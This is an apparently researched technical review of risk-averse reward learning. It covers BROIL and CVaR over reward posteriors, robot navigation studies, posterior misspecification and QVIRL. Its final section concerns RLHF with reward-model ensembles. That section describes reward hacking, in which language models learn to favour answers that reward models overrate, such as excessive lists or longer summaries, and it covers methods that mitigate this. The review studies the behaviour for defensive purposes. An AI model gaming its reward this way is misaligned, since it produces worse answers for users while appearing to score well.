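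Brown and Niekum also tried improving a policy, in a small navigation problem with white and red cells rather than in the driving task. They repeatedly made the single-state action change that most reduced the VaR of the loss. The final policy avoided the red cells. Such a search can get stuck at a local optimum, for the reasons given earlier about VaR. BROIL's linear program could minimize the CVaR of the same loss exactly if each constant bᵢ were set to the best possible return under hypothesis i.

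### Terrain missing from the demonstrations

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) used a reward posterior to control a robot's route. A person steered a simulated ground vehicle through part of a village, keeping almost entirely to asphalt and occasionally touching grass. The test areas contained mud, which was absent from that part of the village.

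Their reward model has one weight each for grass, mud and asphalt. Each weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1, giving 64 reward hypotheses. After calculating the posterior, they measure the uncertainty of each weight by its entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all four values are equally likely. If the entropy reaches a threshold, the robot uses the lowest possible weight for that terrain. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean. An ordinary route planner then uses this single set of weights, which takes less computation than planning with many reward functions.

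Unlike CVaR, entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are, not how bad the outcomes are. Suppose a terrain's weight is 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The entropy is low, so under the entropy rule the robot would use the mean, 0.7, and drive across. CVaR at α = 0.9 would value each step there at −2. The entropy rule also treats each terrain separately, before planning starts, so it cannot account for correlations between weights or how much of the route crosses each terrain.

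The trials did not test the cautious part of the rule. Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99, and the highest entropy they report is 0.981, so under their rule every weight was a posterior mean. The published weights fit this, since the mud weight with a uniform prior was −0.69, not −2. In BROIL's terms, the robot was planning at λ = 1.

The comparison method was maximum entropy IRL, which left the weight for mud at its starting value of zero because the demonstrations contained no mud. It gave grass a weight of −0.30, so the robot preferred mud to grass. The results are averages over five runs in each of three test areas:

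| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route in mud, Bayesian with uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of route in mud, Bayesian with informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of route in mud, maximum entropy IRL | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Path length, Bayesian with uniform prior | 335.8 | 436.0 | 454.6 |
| Path length, Bayesian with informed prior | 343.4 | 431.0 | 492.6 |
| Path length, maximum entropy IRL | 327.0 | 267.2 | 465.0 |

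The Bayesian robots avoided mud because the range of allowed weights was mostly negative. If the demonstrations show that asphalt has a weight of 1 but give no information about the other terrains, the uniform prior gives mud an average weight of −0.6. (The average would be −0.5 if the prior did not exclude the case in which all three weights are equal.) With a range from −1 to 2, the average would have been positive, and the same method might have steered the robots toward mud. The trials therefore show the benefit of a pessimistic prior. In the second area, this caution made the route over 60% longer, which would be unnecessary if the mud were harmless.

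### Caution applied to each map cell

More recent off-road systems learn a cost for every cell of a map. In *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), a network learns these costs by IRL from recorded drives and also fills in parts of the map that the sensors have not yet seen. It produces a range of possible costs, which the system must reduce to one number per cell before planning a route. CVaR is often used for this step in off-road driving. In tests on a real vehicle, combining map completion with risk estimates led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% higher speeds. That result does not separate the effect of caution about costs from the effect of a better map.

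Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, trained a network with several outputs, each producing a different cost map, on data from remote operators. Their system combines the maps using CVaR and sets the tail level from a questionnaire about each operator's attitude to speed and risk, which is a practical way to choose a level of caution. In experiments with 15 operators and 225 drives, the recommended routes came within 0.17 metres of the routes of aggressive operators and 0.15 metres of those of conservative ones, by a standard measure of distance between paths. Operators' self-reported workload fell from 34.7 to 22.2 when they received recommendations. But the comparison was with no recommendations, so it provides little evidence about CVaR. The maps also come from network outputs trained on different samples of the data, and their frequencies need not match posterior probabilities.

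Applying CVaR to each cell can give a different route from applying it to the whole return. Suppose a route crosses cells A and B, and two hypotheses are equally probable. Under the first, A has a cost of 10 and B has a cost of 0; under the second, these costs are swapped. The route's total cost is 10 under both hypotheses. With α = 0.5, a planner that applies CVaR cell by cell assigns a cost of 10 to each cell, so it would prefer a detour with a certain cost of 15 to a route it evaluates at 20. BROIL would take the direct route. Like rectangularity, the cell-by-cell method adds up bad outcomes that cannot happen together. The two methods agree when all the uncertain cells are good or bad together, as with a single unfamiliar terrain.

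### Risk from an erratic driver

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) optimized CVaR in a driving game with a known reward. A car must follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader randomly goes straight, speeds up, slows down, changes lane or brakes hard. Hard braking has a probability of 0.002 each time, so it happens in about 4% of episodes. The aim was to improve the worst 1% of episodes (α = 0.99 in BROIL's convention).

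A standard CVaR policy gradient learns from only the worst four episodes in a batch of 400, and its CVaR here was worse than a risk-neutral driver's. Greenberg and colleagues instead start training with all the episodes and gradually narrow to the worst, so the agent still learns from successful driving. They also make the simulator produce dangerous leader behaviour more often than normal, and the algorithm corrects for this when it updates the policy. The resulting driver kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and had a CVaR cost 28% lower than the other methods'.

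This gain does not carry over to BROIL, because BROIL does not guard against chance events such as the leader's random actions. With only one reward hypothesis, its objective would be the same as the risk-neutral driver's for any value of λ, and that driver had occasional accidents in this game.

The training methods may be more useful. Narrowing the focus gradually suggests that starting at λ = 1 and lowering it during training might reduce PG-BROIL's instability near λ = 0. The altered sampling is less useful because PG-BROIL already scores every rollout under every hypothesis. Luo and Delage also point out that this sampling requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness.

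### Uncertainty about crashing

In *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024), the risk is partly epistemic. A small off-road car learns to drive fast by trial and error, with its speed towards the next checkpoint as the reward. Several networks each predict a distribution of future returns. Their predictions tend to differ more for unfamiliar actions, and taking the CVaR of the combined predictions lowers the value assigned to those actions. The car also starts with a low speed limit, which rises as the predictions become more certain.

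On a real car at one-tenth scale, this method had two failures during training, compared with four for soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. It also reached 3.32 metres per second instead of 2.92. Such small counts prove little, but the simulations are more convincing. They averaged five training runs, with these totals for failures and final speeds in metres per second:

| Method | Failures, flat ground | Speed, flat | Failures, bumpy ground | Speed, bumpy |
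|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| RACER without its epistemic component | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

Accounting for epistemic uncertainty cut failures by about 40% on both surfaces without lowering speed. More caution did not always improve performance, which was best at a tail level of around 0.9 and fell sharply from 0.95 upwards.

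Of the driving results, RACER's is the most encouraging for applying CVaR to epistemic uncertainty. But RACER's uncertainty is about what will happen, and the car can reduce it by driving. A rollover ends the episode, and the networks learn from it. An imitation learner that damages a flower bed receives no such signal, because it never observes the true reward. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that fewer failures also helped their networks learn, which may explain why the cautious car became faster. There is no reason to expect the same benefit when the reward hypotheses stay fixed during training.

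### A driving test for BROIL

No driving or field-robot study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have optimized the CVaR of return over a reward posterior. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies CVaR to possible traffic movements, and *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) applies a risk measure to uncertain vehicle dynamics. *Return Capping* includes a simulated vehicle with random road costs, but the simulator draws a new cost each time the vehicle uses a road. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) infers reward posteriors for a highway simulator, but its reference for judging CVaR policies is available only for gridworlds.

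Brown and Niekum's driving simulator would be a good first test for BROIL. Its features distinguish at most 640 states, few enough for BROIL's linear program once someone has estimated the transition probabilities. The demonstrator never leaves the road or hits a car, so the demonstration does not show which is worse, or whether one off-road strip is more dangerous than the other. Blocking all three lanes would force the car to choose between a collision and either strip. Different reward hypotheses would favour different choices, as in the harder two-region test suggested for Pointmass.

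For each trial, the researchers would draw a true reward, simulate a demonstration and infer a posterior. They would then use that same posterior to plan for the mean reward, for the worst sampled reward, and for BROIL's objective with λ and α fixed in advance. It would also be useful to compare these with a mean-reward planner that adds a fixed penalty for anything absent from the demonstration. With 1,000 trials, the worst 5% would contain 50 true rewards.

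If the simulated demonstrator follows the assumed model, mean-reward planning will have the best average, apart from sampling error. The trials would measure how much BROIL lowers that average and how much it improves the worst cases. They should also record each episode's outcome, because BROIL may hedge by choosing randomly between the two off-road strips.

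## How far the policy depends on the posterior it is given

In the driving test proposed above, the posterior would be correct because the simulated demonstrator behaves exactly as Bayesian IRL assumes. Real posteriors can be wrong, and a conference reviewer of the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues asked for theory or experiments showing how BROIL performs in that case. Brown and colleagues agreed that BROIL, like all Bayesian methods, depends heavily on the quality of the distribution. The published paper refers readers without a good prior to statistical techniques that limit the harm from a misspecified one, but it includes no experiment with a wrong posterior.

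The policy is robust only to the uncertainty in the posterior. The paper disclaims any guarantee of safety and notes that financial systems use risk measures and still occasionally crash.

### A true reward outside the sampled set

CVaR evaluates a policy under a pessimistic reweighting of the posterior. This reweighting can only multiply each hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis with zero probability keeps zero weight, however badly the policy would perform under it.

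Suppose a delivery robot can save 5 units by cutting across two cells of an unfamiliar surface. The sampled hypotheses value each cell at 0, −1 or −2, but the true value is −10:

| Value of each cell | Posterior probability | Gain from crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| −2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| −10 (true) | 0 | −15 |

Crossing is better under every sampled hypothesis, so BROIL crosses at every λ and α. A max-min method that uses the same samples also crosses.

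Giving the true value even a small probability would change this. If it had a probability of 0.01, the tail at α = 0.95 would be one fifth true value and four fifths the −2 hypothesis, giving a CVaR of 0.2 × (−15) + 0.8 × 1 = −2.2. The robot would then go around for any λ below about 0.39. Designers can therefore add a particular disaster to the hypotheses by hand, but only if they foresee it.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

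If the model of how people act is wrong, the posterior may give the true reward almost no probability, even if the prior includes it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any of the usual models, including the Boltzmann model used in Bayesian IRL. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

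According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Boltzmann model is robust to several forms of misspecification, whereas a model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator is robust to none. However, no standard model is robust to even slight errors in the transition probabilities or the discounting, and BROIL's version of Bayesian IRL takes both as known.

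Suppose a person keeps choosing a reward of 1 now over a reward of x ten steps later. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, this choice is right for any x below 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.87. An agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers that x is probably below 1.67. Each further choice makes the agent more confident, so values between 1.67 and 2.87 get almost no probability. More data therefore narrows the posterior around the wrong answer and removes from the tail the hypotheses BROIL would need. The theorems establish that such errors are possible, but they don't establish how often the errors are large in practice.

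Bajgar and colleagues tested what happens when β, the assumed reliability of the demonstrator, is wrong. They simulated four kinds of demonstrator in gridworlds, ranging from random to optimal, and ran their inference method on each with all four values of β. They used 30 random seeds and 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the method predicted the best actions most accurately when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating β also appeared to do less harm than overestimating it.

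A low β should also make BROIL more cautious in most cases, because more hypotheses keep substantial probability. But those extra hypotheses led the return version to contradict a correct demonstration on Brown and colleagues' grid, so a low β does not reliably fix misspecification.

### Constants and shaping terms

Even unlimited demonstrations cannot distinguish some reward functions from one another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this ambiguity as harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Ordinary planning often meets that condition where BROIL does not.

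One such ambiguity is potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for terminal states, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum over a whole trajectory, each Φ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s), leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount. The values of all actions in a state s also change by −Φ(s), so the Boltzmann model predicts the same behaviour as before.

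If episodes never end, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, with Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the agent can end the episode, the constant affects behaviour because it changes how much reward the agent gains or loses by taking longer. On Brown and colleagues' grid, for example, the demonstrator's walk to the exit is evidence that each step has a negative reward.

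As with the constant in TrashBot, such a shift can still change which hypotheses form the tail, and with them the best policy. Take the earlier actions A and B, with two equally probable hypotheses, α = 0.5 and λ = 0, and lower all returns under one hypothesis by 10:

| | Returns of A | Returns of B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4 and 0 | 0 and 3 | A with probability 3/7 |
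| Hypothesis 1 lowered by 10 | −6 and 0 | −10 and 3 | Always A |
| Hypothesis 2 lowered by 10 | 4 and −10 | 0 and −7 | Always B |

If the shifts come from shaping, no demonstration can distinguish these three rows, so the prior alone determines which hypothesis the agent guards against. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered the same zero-point problem with features.

Shaping terms cancel in the baseline regret, as a change of zero point does, if the policy and the demonstrator have the same distribution of starting states. If a recording stops after T steps without reaching a terminal state, there is again a remainder, here γᵀΦ(s_T), where Φ is the shaping potential.

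How much this ambiguity matters depends on the reward model. A model with a separate reward for every state and action can express any shaping term on average over the next state. A model with a few hand-chosen features usually cannot express these terms, in which case the posterior contains little of the ambiguity.

### Fixing the scale of each hypothesis

Baseline regret still depends on the scale of the rewards under each hypothesis. If the rewards under one hypothesis triple, the policy's gain or loss relative to the demonstrator under that hypothesis triples too.

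Demonstrations give little help in choosing the scale of the reward. The Boltzmann model depends on β and the action values only through their product, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β, and a very consistent demonstrator may either care a great deal about the task or just be careful.

Brown and colleagues therefore rescale every weight vector to length one, on the grounds that scaling a reward does not change its optimal policy. That is true of each hypothesis separately, but BROIL averages over hypotheses, and their relative scales determine how much each one affects the average.

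Suppose a robot can cross one cell of lava to avoid five cells of grass. Under one hypothesis, with a probability of 0.9, grass has a weight of −1 and lava a weight of 0. Under the other, grass again has a weight of −1 but lava has a weight of −100. Rescaling changes the second pair to about −0.01 and −1 and leaves the first as it was:

| | Gain if lava is harmless | Gain if lava is harmful | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.9 | Robot crosses if |
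|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 5 | −95 | −5 | −95 | Never |
| Weights of length one | 5 | −0.95 | 4.4 | −0.95 | λ > 0.18 |

Rescaling turns a hypothesis in which lava is disastrous into one in which grass carries almost no penalty. Lava is still as bad relative to grass within that hypothesis, but the loss from crossing it is now small compared with the gain under the other hypothesis. Even a policy optimized for the mean reward now crosses the lava instead of avoiding it.

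The norm used to scale the reward weights also affects which policy BROIL prefers. Javed and colleagues describe the weights in the Reacher experiment as having a Euclidean length of one, but in their appendix they say that the absolute values of the weights sum to one. Suppose one hypothesis values only feature 1 and an equally probable one values features 1 and 2 equally. A policy encounters feature 1 one more time than the demonstrator does and feature 2 two fewer times. Relative to the demonstrator, it gains 1 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, it loses 0.71 if the weights have a Euclidean length of one, or 0.5 if their absolute values sum to one. At α = 0.5, BROIL prefers this policy to copying the demonstrator if λ is above 0.83 with Euclidean length, or above 0.67 with the sum of absolute values.

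When the task allows it, a better way to set the scale is to give one familiar outcome the same value under every hypothesis, as the original lava weights do with grass. This works only if people agree on how bad that outcome is.

### How many samples a tail needs

Another 2020 reviewer asked how errors in MCMC sampling affect BROIL's policies. Brown and colleagues describe their linear program as a sample average approximation, a standard technique that replaces a continuous distribution with a finite set of samples. The approximation improves with more samples, but only a small share of them falls in the tail.

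For a fixed policy and independent samples, the approximate requirements are:

| Goal | 5% tail (α = 0.95) | 1% tail (α = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of at least one sample in the tail | 59 samples | 299 samples |
| An average of 20 samples in the tail | 400 | 2,000 |
| A standard error in CVaR of one tenth of the posterior's standard deviation | 600 | 2,100 |

The last row assumes that the policy's performance is normally distributed over the posterior. Heavier tails require more samples, and rare disasters require even more. A sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001, and a sample of 2,000 still has a 14% chance.

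MCMC samples are correlated, so they carry less information than independent ones. Brown and colleagues tuned their sampler to accept about 40% of proposals, and it repeats the current hypothesis whenever it rejects one. Keeping every fifth sample reduces the repetition, but about 8% of the retained samples may still be exact copies of the one before, since the chance of five rejections in a row is about 0.6⁵.

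If the correlation between neighbouring retained samples is 0.8 and is multiplied by 0.8 with each further step, 2,000 samples are equivalent to about 2,000 × 0.2/1.8 = 222 independent ones. A 1% tail then contains the equivalent of about two independent samples. Brown and colleagues do not report the correlation in their samples, which may have been much lower.

Javed and colleagues kept only 20 samples, spaced nearly a thousand steps apart. The samples were probably only slightly correlated, and because the rewards were linear, keeping many more would have required little extra computation.

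A sampler can also miss a whole peak of the posterior, in which case its samples look consistent but misrepresent the posterior. Starting several samplers from very different reward hypotheses helps to detect this. Scoring the finished policy on fresh posterior samples helps to detect a different problem, which is that the policy may have overfit the first set. Neither check can detect an incorrect model of the demonstrator.

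### Inferring action values in place of rewards

Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning that slows Bayesian IRL. Their method, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), infers action values first and then computes the rewards from them, which is a simple calculation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

If an action is worth 5, the best action in the next state is worth 4, and γ = 0.9, the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4.

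ValueWalk, the sampler from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same calculation but still relies on MCMC. QVIRL uses variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a distribution from a convenient family, here Gaussian, until it is close to the posterior. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and standard deviation of the action value, along with numbers that determine its correlation with other action values. The correlations matter because demonstrations reveal only differences between the values of actions in a state, not their overall level.

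Training raises the probability of the demonstrated actions and penalizes reward distributions that are far from the prior. The calculation needs two approximations. The largest of several Gaussian values is not Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that approximately matches its mean and variance. It also uses an approximate formula for the average softmax probability, which has no closed form.

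### Mean and CVaR policies against a reference posterior

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with ValueWalk on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. Each gridworld had five demonstrations of at most five steps, so the demonstrator visited at most 25 of the 64 cells. They used ValueWalk's 5,000 samples as the reference posterior. They also tested AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only one estimate of each action value.

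QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward of a cell 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL, which was therefore badly overconfident. These results test how well the methods approximate the posterior, but not the assumptions behind it, because the researchers drew the true rewards from the prior and simulated a demonstrator with the β that the methods assumed.

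For each method, they then computed a policy for the posterior mean and one for the CVaR of return at α = 0.9. In BROIL's terms, these are λ = 1 and λ = 0. All the posterior scores below use ValueWalk's samples, whichever method produced the policy:

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean over the reference posterior | CVaR over the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
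| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

Returns in each gridworld are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100, both under the true reward. A return averaged over the posterior can exceed 100 because other rewards in the posterior may offer higher returns.

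With ValueWalk's posterior, optimizing CVaR raised the tail average by 2.2 points, lowered the mean by 4.4 and made almost no difference under the true reward. The trade was much worse with QVIRL, which gained 0.7 points in the tail for a loss of 16.8 in the mean. The standard errors of these tail averages are between 2.3 and 3.9 points, so neither tail gain is firmly established. (All the policies faced the same gridworlds, so a comparison within each world might be more precise.)

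Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tail of the posterior less well than its mean. Its Gaussian approximation may be part of the reason. In a separate three-by-three gridworld, many of the true reward posteriors had a longer tail on the low-reward side, which a Gaussian cannot represent because it is symmetric.

AVRIL's results are the closest this test comes to evidence about a wrong posterior. Planning for its mean reward did worse than acting at random, while planning for CVaR raised the true return by 59 points. Caution can therefore reduce the harm from a bad posterior. But the CVaR policy still scored about half as much as either ValueWalk policy, and the comparison covers only one kind of error. Bajgar and colleagues write that optimizing CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's mean return rose from 5.4 to 27.1.

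The policy that was optimal for the true reward scored only 64.0 on the posterior mean, and its CVaR was below zero. It crossed cells that the demonstrator had never visited, where the posterior allowed for negative rewards. A cautious planner would reasonably reject this policy, because nothing in the demonstrations showed that those cells were safe. But a low posterior CVaR does not prove that a policy is bad, because scoring policies across the posterior, as Brown and colleagues did on their grid, measures how well the evidence supports them.

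More evidence would help more here than changing λ. QVIRL can use its uncertainty to choose which states to request more demonstrations from. In the gridworlds, its choices worked nearly as well as ValueWalk's. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, they worked substantially better than random requests.

### Highway driving, Atari and the cost of a posterior

Bajgar and colleagues also applied QVIRL to a highway simulator in which a car changes lanes and speed among other vehicles. It reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations and less variation between runs than the other methods, although all of them reached expert level with three demonstrations. On two Atari games, it learned from raw images and 20 demonstrations:

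| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn, a method with a single reward estimate | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

The highway and Atari results show that QVIRL can learn to perform these tasks well, but none of them comes from a CVaR policy, so they do not test whether the tail of QVIRL's posterior is accurate enough for BROIL.

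Computing the posterior is much less of an obstacle than it was. In 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote that repeated planning made it difficult to obtain posteriors in complex control tasks. Bayesian REX already avoided that planning when people could rank the demonstrations, and QVIRL avoids it without rankings. Outside Atari, each QVIRL training run took 2 to 15 minutes on one CPU core. Among the Atari games, Pong took about 90 minutes on a single GPU and Space Invaders about seven hours.

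The accuracy of the posterior's tail is now the harder problem. In continuous tasks, QVIRL's training objective includes an adjustable weight on the prior, so the width of the posterior depends partly on tuning. The network also learns only from the states in its training data and may assign an arbitrary level of uncertainty to others. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding states that the demonstrator did not visit.

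Researchers could test the posterior's tail in the highway simulator without a reference posterior by using simulated demonstrators, as in the driving test proposed for BROIL. For a fixed policy, the return under the true reward should fall below the posterior's VaR at α = 0.95 in about 5% of trials. A much higher rate would mean the tail was too thin to use with BROIL.

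## Language-model training with several reward models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start from a model trained to imitate example answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

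A reward model can be accurate on average and still overrate certain kinds of answer. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, training then pushes the language model toward those answers. The score keeps rising while the answers' real quality falls, which researchers call reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons can serve as reward hypotheses, so BROIL's weighted sum of mean and CVaR could apply to them. No published study appears to have trained a language model to maximize that sum over a reward posterior. The closest experiments combine scores from an ensemble of reward models in simpler ways.

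### Mean, lowest score and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Two invented sets of five scores show how these differ from BROIL's objective:

| Rule | Scores 3, 2, 2, 1, −3 | Scores 5, 1, 0, 0, −1 |
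|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest score | −3 | −1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| BROIL with λ = 0.5, α = 0.8 | −1 | 0 |

The variance penalty treats the two answers alike, although the reward models disagree about the second mostly over how good it is. The penalty gives the second answer a lower score than any of the five reward models does. CVaR, by contrast, depends only on the low scores.

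Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, mostly using five reward models of 44 million parameters each. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons and judged the results in place of people. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When they generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With flipped labels, averaging the reward models' scores still led to over-optimization, but the other two ways of combining the scores did not.

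In PPO training, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimization when combined with a drift penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and found less benefit from caution. They pretrained five networks from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They then used the reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the starting model. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained network, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Taking the lowest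 score worked less well overall than the other ways of combining scores, though the differences were generally small.

Arbitrary constants, which affect BROIL, were also a problem for Eisenstein and colleagues, since each reward model can add its own constant to all of a prompt's scores. If one reward model adds 10 to every answer's score, it will almost never give the lowest score, so it will have almost no effect under the worst-case rule. They therefore trained the reward models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

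### Reward-Robust RLHF

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, came closest to BROIL's objective. The two objectives are:

- BROIL: λ × (mean over the posterior) + (1 − λ) × CVaR
- Reward-Robust RLHF: λ × (return under a nominal reward) + (1 − λ) × (lowest return over the ensemble)

Both returns in the second objective include the usual drift penalty. The worst-case term is close to BROIL's, since with five equally probable reward models the CVaR equals the lowest return whenever α is at least 0.8. The first term differs more, because at λ = 1 BROIL uses the average of all the hypotheses, while Reward-Robust RLHF relies on one.

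Yan and colleagues used a reward model with five output heads on a shared network, each trained on a fifth of the data. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation for the score of an answer, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward. The standard deviation is a doubtful measure of confidence because, for a given target score, the expected training loss is (mean − target)² + (standard deviation)², which is lowest at a standard deviation of zero however wrong the mean is.

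They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for 800 PPO steps at each of six values of λ. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 15 benchmarks that measure it, and the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average after 200 steps | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| Average after 800 steps | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
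| GSM8K after 800 steps | 35.7 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 31.5 |

The starting model scored 62.8 on average and 33.2 on GSM8K, so training on the nominal reward alone made its mathematics worse.

Yan and colleagues report that λ = 0.4 improved accuracy by 2.42% over λ = 1 after 800 steps. The 2.42% matches their figures if it is an average of relative changes. The average gain is about 1.1 percentage points, and GSM8K accounts for 30% of it. The GSM8K gap of 4.8 points is a little over two standard errors for 1,000 problems, and the tables include no measure of variation between training runs.

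Including the worst case seems to have helped, but there is little evidence that blending it with the nominal reward helped further. After 800 steps, the averages for λ from 0 to 0.6 are within 0.2 points of one another. The benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether people preferred the answers.

The comparison with λ = 1 also mixes the effect of caution with that of using more heads, because the worst-case term uses all five heads and the nominal term uses only one. Training on the mean of the heads is a better control. Yan and colleagues found that λ = 0.6 beat the mean on most of the datasets where PPO had a significant effect. This supports being somewhat more cautious than averaging, contrary to the results of Eisenstein and colleagues.

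Yan and colleagues' method also differs from BROIL in where it takes the minimum. The written objective takes the lowest of the reward models' average returns over all prompts, but the description of training suggests that they took the lowest score for each answer. Taking the minimum for each answer would combine low scores from different reward models, which is overcautious in the same way as applying CVaR separately to each cell of a map.

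### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble is not a calibrated posterior, because its members can make the same mistakes. They usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained network. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent reward hacking when all the heads are wrong in a similar way.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that lists made up about 8% of the answers in their assistant data, but roughly 50% of answers after training with an ensemble. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models rewarded the same habits, so no choice of λ or α would have removed them.

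Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that reward models' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as for an answer that is better by that amount and judged correctly. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a human check or a test with a known answer.

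They also estimate how much independent information an ensemble contains. With J members of equal error variance and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the effective number of members is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Their four-member ensembles had an effective size of about 1.5, which corresponds to an error correlation of ρ ≈ 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. The true effective size may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by the ensemble.

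In a small test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Ranking the answers by their lowest score across the models put a correct answer first for 13 problems, and ranking them by their mean score did so for 12. No rule was reliably better than the mean. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak (only 3% were correct), so the test could not have detected a modest advantage.

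Bayesian methods offer an alternative to ensembles. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, and a Bayesian linear head, which puts a Gaussian posterior on the final layer of a reward model. It used base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but no method was consistently best, and larger models tended to be more overconfident. The study did not train language models with these rewards, and a reward model that is well calibrated on ordinary pairs of answers may be poorly calibrated on the unusual answers that such training produces.

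### The drift penalty as a pull towards imitation

RLHF already has a form of caution that the BROIL experiments lacked. The drift penalty subtracts κ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. (Papers usually call this weight β.) The best policy for a reward r then gives answer y a probability proportional to

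π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/κ)

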